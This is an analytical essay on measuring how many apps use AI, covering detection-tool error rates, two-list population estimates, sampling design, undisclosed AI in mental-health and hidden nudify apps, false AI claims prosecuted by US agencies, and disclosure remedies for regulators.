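Liu and colleagues found AI components in 378 of 382 apps flagged by Li and colleagues' tool, AI Discriminator. Using that share as the tool's precision and 84% as its recall gives an estimate of about 67,000 AI apps, or 0.9% of the archive. This is more useful than −0.3%, but it still covers only AI that leaves recognisable traces in an app's files.

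### Why accuracy for components does not fit the formula

For their newer set of apps, Liu and colleagues report that LLMAID, their detection tool, had a precision of 97.32% and a recall of 91.01%. These figures can't be used in the first formula, because it uses specificity rather than precision, and because both figures describe components, whereas the flagged share describes apps. Substituting precision for specificity would give a plausible-looking but meaningless prevalence of 37%.

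LLMAID can be much more or much less accurate for apps than for components. It flags an app if it finds at least one AI component. If it missed 9% of components at random, it would miss 9% of apps with one AI component but fewer than 1% of apps with two.

False alarms build up in the same way, since one mistake is enough to flag an app that has no AI. In the test on 382 apps, the published figures imply that LLMAID wrongly flagged about 56 of roughly 46,000 non-AI components, or 0.12%. The apps averaged about 120 such components each. An app with that many components and no AI would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so a specificity of 99.88% for components would fall to about 86% for apps.

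In practice LLMAID seems to do better than that, probably because its mistakes are not random. The manual check failed to confirm AI in three of 86 apps, which suggests about 29 false alarms among the 820 newer apps that only LLMAID had flagged. If the 2,453 unflagged apps really had no AI, a specificity of 86% would have produced nearly 400. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the figures for components, so to correct a count of apps they have to measure accuracy by checking apps.

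### Estimating a total from two lists

A different correction uses two lists that cover the same population and needs no error rates. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose they catch 100, mark them and put them back, then catch another 50 and find marks on ten. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake has about 500.

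For apps, let *n1* and *n2* be the numbers of AI apps on the two lists, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (*m* / *n2*) should be about the same as the share of all AI apps on the first (*n1* / *N*). Setting the two equal gives:

*N* = *n1* × *n2* / *m*

The two-list, or capture-recapture, method estimates the total number of AI apps by multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by their overlap. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, AI Discriminator flagged 603 apps, LLMAID flagged 1,366, and 546 were on both lists. The estimate is 603 × 1,366 / 546, or about 1,509 AI apps among the 3,819. But the paper's breakdown of the overlap gives AI Discriminator a total of 555, which lowers the estimate to about 1,389. The two tools together would then have flagged 1,375 apps and missed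 about 14.

The counts also include apps wrongly identified as using AI. AI Discriminator flagged seven apps only because of terms in data files, and the manual check suggests that 3.5% of LLMAID's extra apps are mistakes. Removing both groups lowers the estimate to about 1,340.

The overlap also gives an estimate of each tool's recall. AI Discriminator found 546 of LLMAID's 1,366 apps, or 40%, less than half the 84% it achieved in its own test. Using the older 84% figure to correct a count of newer apps would have left the total far too low.

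### Shared blind spots

An estimate of only 14 missed apps is hard to believe. Both tools have trouble with disguised names, and both miss AI behind a relay server. The lists are therefore not independent, and the formula gives a low estimate of missed apps when the lists largely agree, even if they agree because both tools missed the same apps.

An invented example shows the size of the error. A store has 1,000 AI apps, half with readable code and half with disguised code. Two tools each find 90% of the readable apps and 10% of the disguised ones.

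| | Readable apps | Disguised apps | All AI apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by tool A | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Found by tool B | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Found by both | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Two-list estimate | 500 | 500 | 610 |
| True number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The estimate for the whole store is 610, nearly 400 too low. If neither tool could find any of the disguised apps, the estimate would fall to 500. Estimating each group separately gives the right total, but only because both tools find at least a few disguised apps and the researchers know which group each app belongs to.

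Two very different methods can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose that 500 apps run AI on the phone and 500 run it in the cloud. Static analysis finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while traffic analysis does the reverse. Each method finds 500 apps, but only 90 are on both lists, so the estimate is nearly 2,800 instead of 1,000. Researchers therefore need to know what each method tends to miss before they can interpret the overlap.

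### Norway and the UK

The overlap between government AI registers shows when a two-list estimate is worth making. Das and Guha compared national registers with a European collection and confirmed matching records by hand.

| | National register | European collection | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 |

The Norwegian estimate of 242 systems is at least plausible. The two lists together contain 196 different systems, so the estimate implies that about 46 are on neither. The estimate is also fairly stable, since one more match between the lists would lower it only to 237.

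For the UK, one more match would lower the estimate from 2,993 to 2,565, and six more would halve it. Six missed matches are quite possible, given the differences in names and reporting units that Das and Guha describe. The two lists may also follow different rules about what to include. If one lists mainly pilots and the other mainly working systems, they will have few entries in common, however few systems the government has. We therefore can't tell from the estimate of 2,993 how many AI systems the UK government uses. The same formula gives more than 28,000 systems for the Netherlands, from an overlap of nine records.

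Even Norway's lists don't fully meet the conditions. Pilots made up 68.8% of the European collection's Norwegian records that matched the national register, but only 35.3% of those that didn't. That means about 85% of the pilots had a match, compared with 58% of the other systems. Some kinds of system were easier to find or match than others, so 242 is a rough figure.

Permanent identifiers would make apps much easier to match across lists, but the lists would also need to use the same definition of AI. A list of apps with generative AI and a list of apps with any trained model can't be combined to correct an incomplete count, even if both are accurate.

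### Designing a sound estimate

A better estimate starts with a random sample from a list of every app in a store. Liu and colleagues had something close to such a list for Google Play, but they filtered it by app description before sampling, so their sample could not include any apps the filter had removed.

If 20% of apps use AI, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between 17.5% and 22.5%, whether the store has 100,000 apps or two million. Screening 1,000 apps by hand would cost about $1,650 at the rate Gao and colleagues paid their student testers.

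#### Weighting by users

A simple random sample would contain very few of the apps that people use most. Researchers can instead sample popular and less popular apps separately and then weight the results. In a hypothetical store of 100,000 apps where the top 1,000 account for 80% of all use, they could examine 500 of those and 500 of the rest.

| | Apps in store | Share of use | Apps examined | With AI |
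|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 1,000 | 80% | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| All others | 99,000 | 20% | 500 | 50 (10%) |

The researchers found AI in 350 of the 1,000 apps they examined, but that 35% reflects only how they divided their sample. Weighting by the number of apps in each group gives 10.5% for the store. Weighting by how much each group is used gives 50%, if AI apps are used about as much as other apps in the same group. Both weighted figures are correct, and researchers should publish both because the first describes what developers make and the second what people are exposed to.

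Download counts are a convenient substitute for measures of use, but they can be compared over time only if the counting method stays the same. Sensor Tower's *2025 State of Mobile* reports that people downloaded apps that mention AI 17 billion times in 2024, about 13% of all downloads. Briskman's later total for the same firm was 7.5 billion (10%) for the first half of 2025, up 52% on a year earlier, which implies about 4.9 billion in the first half of 2024. If both reports counted AI apps the same way, downloads must have jumped to about 12 billion in the second half of 2024 and then fallen to 7.5 billion. It seems more likely that the firm changed how it identified AI apps, so the drop from 13% to 10% is not good evidence of a trend.

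#### Combining methods with manual checks

Researchers should check every app in the sample with several methods, because each method misses different AI. Flagging an app when any method detects AI will find more of the apps that use it, but will also include every method's false positives.

Manual checks can correct for both errors, provided that reviewers examine some of the unflagged apps as well. Suppose the combined methods flag 180 apps in a simple random sample of 1,000. Reviewers check 100 of these and confirm AI in 90. They also check 200 of the 820 unflagged apps and find AI in 20. The estimated number of AI apps is then:

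180 × 0.90 + 820 × 0.10 = 162 + 82 = 244, or 24.4%

These checks also provide the error rates for the earlier formula. The combined methods found 162 of an estimated 244 AI apps (66% recall), with a specificity of about 98%. Both rates were estimated from the same population as the count rather than assumed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged apps, because reviewers check only 200 of them and each one represents about four in the sample. The random choice of those 200 could shift the result by about three percentage points in either direction. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to spend more of their time on apps that seem to have no AI, even though most of those checks will find none.

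Reviewers can still miss AI that runs on a company's servers, so they should mark unclear apps as "could not tell" and ask the developers about them. If reviewers confirm AI in 244 of 1,000 apps, rule it out in 600 and can't decide about 156, they should report a range of 24% to 40%. Counting the undecided apps as having no AI would give a more precise figure, but it would probably be too low.

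## How does the gap between declared and actual use affect oversight?

A corrected total of apps that use AI can be accurate without identifying the undeclared ones. If a sample suggests that 244 of 1,000 apps use AI and developers have declared 150 of them, a regulator can estimate that about 94 are undeclared but does not know which ones, so it cannot inspect those apps or warn their users.

The gap includes products that use AI without declaring it and products that claim to use AI but don't. US agencies have acted against companies for falsely claiming to use AI. For undeclared AI, the closest cases are about privacy.

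### Mental-health apps that do not name their AI providers

Georgiou and colleagues compared the behaviour of 25 Android mental-health and life-coaching apps with their privacy policies. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, 12 of the apps had policies that mentioned third-party AI, according to Help Net Security's *Mental health apps are collecting more than emotional conversations*. The revised study, based on data from July, found 14.

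| Privacy policy | Apps |
|---|---|
| Names at least one AI provider | 5 |
| Mentions third-party AI only in general terms, such as "AI services" | 9 |
| Does not mention third-party AI | 11 |

Three of the 11 silent apps (Talkie, Ash and Neurofit) have an AI chatbot as their main interface, so their developers are hardly hiding the AI. But users can't learn from the apps' policies whether another company receives their conversations.

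The omission may even be correct, because a developer that runs its own model has no outside AI provider to disclose. Georgiou and colleagues typed a marker phrase into the apps to see where it went. In the five apps where they could follow it, including Talkie, it went to the developer's own servers, but they could not see whether it was sent on from there.

The evidence of an omission is stronger for Rocky, a coaching app. It sends the text of each coaching message from the phone to an Amazon text-to-speech service, but its policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. The policy does refer to AI in general terms, so a yes-or-no count would treat Rocky's AI use as correctly declared.

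Rosebud, a journaling app, is harder to judge. Its policy names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, but the app downloads a file that lists Google's Gemma among the models it uses. Georgiou and colleagues count this as a gap. But anyone can download and run Gemma without sending data to Google, so the policy could still name every company that receives users' data. It would not name every model, so an investigator who searched policies for apps that use Gemma would miss Rosebud.

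Georgiou and colleagues warn against treating their findings as direct evidence of deliberate misconduct. They cite two privacy enforcement cases. In 2023 the therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of sharing users' mental-health data with Facebook and others despite promising confidentiality. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly over inadequate privacy notices. A developer who failed to mention a model running entirely on the phone would probably not face a similar case.

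### Image apps that concealed a function

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics reported on a network of apps that hid a "nudify" function, which makes fake sexual images of real people from ordinary photos. 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that the investigation began with one Google Play app that offered to change users' hairstyles and clothes. The researchers examined its code, then used configuration data from related websites to find other apps in the network. They identified 444 app records.

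On September 11, 2026, 27 of those apps were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's App Store, so a complete census of both stores that day would have found only 48 listings, about 11% of the total. The researchers also found more than 84,000 matching advertisements on Meta's platforms since January.

WIRED published its own investigation of the network on November 2. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it the related web addresses. Apple said in a statement that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them (quoted in Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and did not comment.

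Apple had already changed its rules on October 16. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) describes a new guideline, 2.5.19, that bans developers from hiding an app's real functions from reviewers. Developers who break it can have their apps removed and lose their membership of Apple's developer programme.

A declaration of AI use would not have exposed this network. The apps posed as ordinary services such as AI pet-photo editors, so their developers could truthfully have answered yes to "Does this app use AI?" while concealing the apps' real purpose.

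Another investigation shows that a safeguard can fail when it depends on developers' own answers. The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group, set up four test accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and downloaded 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put their faces on nude bodies. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) summarises the results, which The Guardian first reported. Two accounts had parental controls, but the Apple one could still download 24 of the apps and the Google one 51. Both stores rely largely on developers to set age ratings, and one face-swapping app was rated suitable for four-year-olds.

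During the research, Apple removed 25 of the apps and Google removed six. Apple later said it had taken action on the rest, but also that some were mainstream editing tools with no such capability. At least one removed app still worked on phones that already had it, so a list of apps currently in the store can understate how many people can still use a harmful app.

The apps identified in *Dangerous by Design*, an earlier Tech Transparency Project report, had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, and 31 of them were rated suitable for minors. The downloads include every use of these apps, so they don't show how many people made abusive images.

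### Companies that claimed AI they did not have

US agencies treat false claims about AI as ordinary deception, so they need no special AI law to act on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings cases on behalf of investors, and the FTC on behalf of consumers. The table gives five examples from 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
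| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to help choose investments | It did not have the AI capabilities it claimed | $225,000 penalty to the SEC, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | SEC order without a fine, January 2025 |
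| DoNotPay, an online legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human one | It had not tested whether this was true | $193,000 payment under an FTC order, February 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed users' purchases | Contractors completed them by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero | SEC and criminal charges against the founder, April 2025 |
| Workado, a software company | Its tool recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Its accuracy on general text was 53% | FTC order against unsupported claims, August 2025 |

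Only Delphia and Nate clearly fit the description "claimed but absent". The other three companies had AI that did less than they claimed, or that they had not properly tested. An inventory that records only whether a product contains AI would be correct for those three, even though their claims misled customers or investors.

Nate is the most relevant case for app inventories, and the detection methods covered earlier would have struggled with it. A tester who recorded the app's traffic would have seen an order go to the company's server and a confirmation come back, but could not have told from the recording whether a model or a person had filled in the checkout form. Investigators would need evidence from inside the company, such as staffing records or server logs.

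These cases are also too few to make store listings reliable. More than 17,000 apps in Apple's top charts mention AI, and a small developer who exaggerates is a less likely target than a company that has raised millions from investors. The cases may deter the boldest claims, but anyone compiling an inventory still has to check the ordinary ones.

### Effects on a regulator

In a hypothetical app store, 1,000 apps use AI and 600 of them declare it. A regulator chooses which apps to inspect from a list of those 600. Serious faults affect 5% of the declared apps and 20% of the undeclared ones.

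| | AI apps | With a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 600 | 30 |
| Undeclared | 400 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 110 |

Even if the regulator inspected every app on the list, it would find only 30 of the 110 faulty apps. It would also report a fault rate of 5% when the true rate is 11%. Nobody knows whether undeclared apps are worse, but even if declared and undeclared apps had the same 5% fault rate, the inspections would still miss 40% of the faulty apps.

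Inspections would also fall only on developers who declared their AI. With 60 inspections a year, each declared app would have a 10% chance of being inspected. The mental-health study contains a small example of the same problem. Georgiou and colleagues describe the five policies that name AI providers as "voluntary admissions in potentially legally binding documents". Rosebud named three providers and drew criticism over a fourth company, while Talkie named none, so the researchers had no list to check.

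Vague declarations make shared faults difficult to trace. Suppose that in July 2026 an investigator had discovered that an Anthropic model responded badly to messages about suicide. From the 25 privacy policies, the investigator could have identified three apps that used the company's models: Rosebud, Aura and Stoic. Another nine policies mentioned AI services without naming them, and 11 did not mention third-party AI. One of the nine apps with unnamed services, Hapday, later named Anthropic in a revised policy. The investigator would have had to contact the developers of the other 22 apps to find out which were affected.

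Declared use of AI can move in the opposite direction from actual use. If the number of apps with AI rises from 200 to 300 while the share that declare it falls from 80% to 40%, the declared total falls from 160 to 120. That could happen if "AI" stopped being a selling point, or if declaring it began to attract inspections. Declared use can also rise when actual use has not, because developers add the term to old features. In either case, a regulator who wanted to know whether a new rule had reduced the use of AI could be misled.

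### Testing four remedies

No single remedy covers both kinds of error. The table is a rough judgement of what each would find.

| Remedy | AI behind a relay server | Model inside another company's SDK | AI claimed but absent | Concealed harmful function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store declarations with random audits | If auditors can ask for server records | Usually | If auditors can ask for server records | Rarely |
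| Compulsory component lists | If they include remote services | If the SDK's supplier declares it | Sometimes | No |
| Reports from model providers | If the provider has to report | No | No | Rarely |
| Researcher access to stores | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |

#### Store declarations with random audits

App stores already ask developers about personal data and age ratings, and could easily add a question about AI. Developers' answers to the existing questions suggest that their answers about AI would be unreliable without checks. An audit should therefore sample apps from the whole store, including any whose developers said the app doesn't use AI.

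Whether audits change behaviour depends on the arithmetic. Suppose that a truthful declaration leads to $2,000 of paperwork, that auditors examine 1% of apps each year, and that they recognise AI in 66% of the AI apps they examine. A developer who hides AI has a 0.66% chance of discovery in a year. For honesty to be cheaper, the penalty would have to exceed about $300,000:

$2,000 / (0.01 × 0.66) ≈ $303,000

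If the paperwork cost only $100, a penalty of about $15,000 would be enough. A short form therefore saves developers time and makes modest penalties effective. Neither penalty would deter someone who can abandon one developer account and open another.

Random audits are good for estimating how many developers give false answers, but poor for finding rare and dangerous apps. Google Play has roughly 2.3 million apps, and 27 of them belonged to the concealed network in September. A random audit of 1,000 apps would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the 27. AI Forensics found the network by following connections from a single suspicious app, so stores need both random audits and investigators who trace such connections.

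#### Compulsory component lists

A component list would be most useful for tracing faults, especially if it named each model and its version. Existing bills of materials could provide the format, but the list would also have to cover remote services.

Developers may not know what to put on the list. When Georgiou and colleagues told the developer of Limbic, a therapy app, that its policy did not disclose microphone access, the developer replied that the app never used the microphone. An SDK for customer support had added the permission automatically. An SDK could add an AI model in the same way.

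Privacy policies for the study's 25 apps named only 19 of the 127 trackers (components that report on users' activity), or 15%, even though the makers of widely used trackers document what they collect and some require developers to tell users about it. This gives a rough idea of how much developers disclose when nobody checks. Leaving a tracker unnamed isn't necessarily illegal, since California's privacy law, for example, requires policies to list only categories of recipients. But the low figure suggests that stores should compare component lists with the app packages they already hold.

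#### Reporting by model providers

Providers could report which products use their models, since they already bill the accounts behind relay servers. They would first need to ask customers for the store identifier of each app, because billing records don't reliably connect accounts to products. A regulator could then compare the providers' reports with the developers' declarations and investigate apps that appeared in only one of the two.

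This would work for most of Rosebud's providers but might fail for Gemma. If Rosebud or a hosting company ran the model on its own machines, Google would have no bill to send and nothing to report. The duty would therefore have to cover companies that host models as well as those that make them. Even then it would miss models that developers run themselves, and developers could switch to those to avoid the reports.

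#### Researcher access to stores

The investigations of image apps show what outsiders can find with limited access. AI Forensics could count the network's advertisements because Meta has a searchable public ad database. App stores have no equivalent record of past and present apps, so the researchers had to reconstruct the network from other traces. A store archive would ideally include removed apps, old versions, developer accounts and past declarations.

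In the EU, the Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to study systemic risks. An application takes time and must concern a defined research question, so this process suits a study better than an urgent search for a faulty product.

Outside scrutiny can lead to quick corrections, though not reliably. Georgiou and colleagues notified all 25 developers on November 15, 2026. By November 19, three had replied, and one of them, Hapday's developer, had updated its policy to name its AI providers. Eight apps still had only general references to AI. Researchers cannot compel developers to answer, so a regulator has to follow up.

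### Objections to more disclosure

New paperwork would burden small developers more than large companies, but exempting small developers would leave out some of the apps that matter most. Neurofit, one of the three chatbot apps with no mention of third-party AI, is in the 10,000-download range on Google Play, while Talkie has more than 10 million downloads. A better way to reduce the burden is to ask every developer a few short questions, let the store fill in what it can detect, and require longer answers only for sensitive functions such as therapy or credit scoring.

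Developers may also regard their choice of model as a trade secret. Disclosing it could reveal their costs or help a competitor copy a feature, and a public list of models might help attackers choose targets. A regulator could keep the detailed list confidential and publish only the function and the type of AI. Some companies seem to place little value on this secrecy, since five of the 25 mental-health developers voluntarily published their providers' names. Others may value it more, and a confidential register can still leak.

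User privacy is a stronger objection to usage reports than to product lists. A regulator can know that a therapy app uses a particular model without seeing anyone's conversations. Auditors can do most of their testing with made-up data, as Georgiou and colleagues did with research accounts and a marker phrase. Usage reports are more sensitive, especially for apps with few users, so providers should supply totals and withhold figures for very small groups.

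An "AI" label could also become so common that it is of little use. If 90% of apps carried one, a user who wanted to avoid AI would learn only which 10% to consider. A spam filter and a companion chatbot would carry the same label. Similarly, California's compulsory warnings about chemicals that can cause cancer appear in so many places that people tend to ignore them.

This is a good argument against a general label for users, but a weaker one against a register for investigators, who can search it by function, provider or model even if nearly every app is on it. Specific notices, such as "Another company's AI will read your journal entries", would be more useful to users.

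### Should rules depend on whether a product uses AI?

Some harmful functions do not need AI. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, points out that early face-swapping methods located facial landmarks and used geometry to fit one face over another. The person in the picture is harmed whether the software used a trained model or fixed rules. On this view, the law should prohibit the harmful function, whatever technology is behind it.

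The US Take It Down Act of 2025 largely follows this approach. It criminalizes publishing certain realistic intimate forgeries without consent, whether they were made with AI or with "any other computer-generated or technological means". The EU's ban on nudification, by contrast, is part of the AI Act and applies to AI systems. A developer whose product used only fixed rules could argue that the EU ban does not apply, but that argument would not help under the US definition.

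Rules about what software does also avoid some of the problems with declarations. A developer cannot escape them by declaring that its software has no AI, and regulators do not have to decide whether a barcode reader counts as AI. The same reasoning applies to false claims, since Nate's alleged deception would have been just as serious if the company had promised purchases by ordinary automation and used people instead.

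But functions can be difficult to define. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps, many with playful descriptions. Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores could be used* reports that 109 of them (70%) could produce non-consensual nude images, and another 16 refused some attempts but allowed others. These apps were not necessarily designed for abuse, and many people use them for jokes. A ban on products with a harmful purpose might therefore miss them, but a ban on everything capable of abuse could cover ordinary photo editors. Apple made a similar complaint about the Tech Transparency Project's list.

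Regulators could instead require safeguards in any app that puts one person's face on another's body, and test whether they work. The study found 30 apps that were neither unsafe nor "partially safe", which suggests that this is feasible. The rule would not need to define AI, but regulators would need an inventory of face-swapping apps to know which ones to test. If many apps failed because of a shared model, regulators would also need to know which apps used it.
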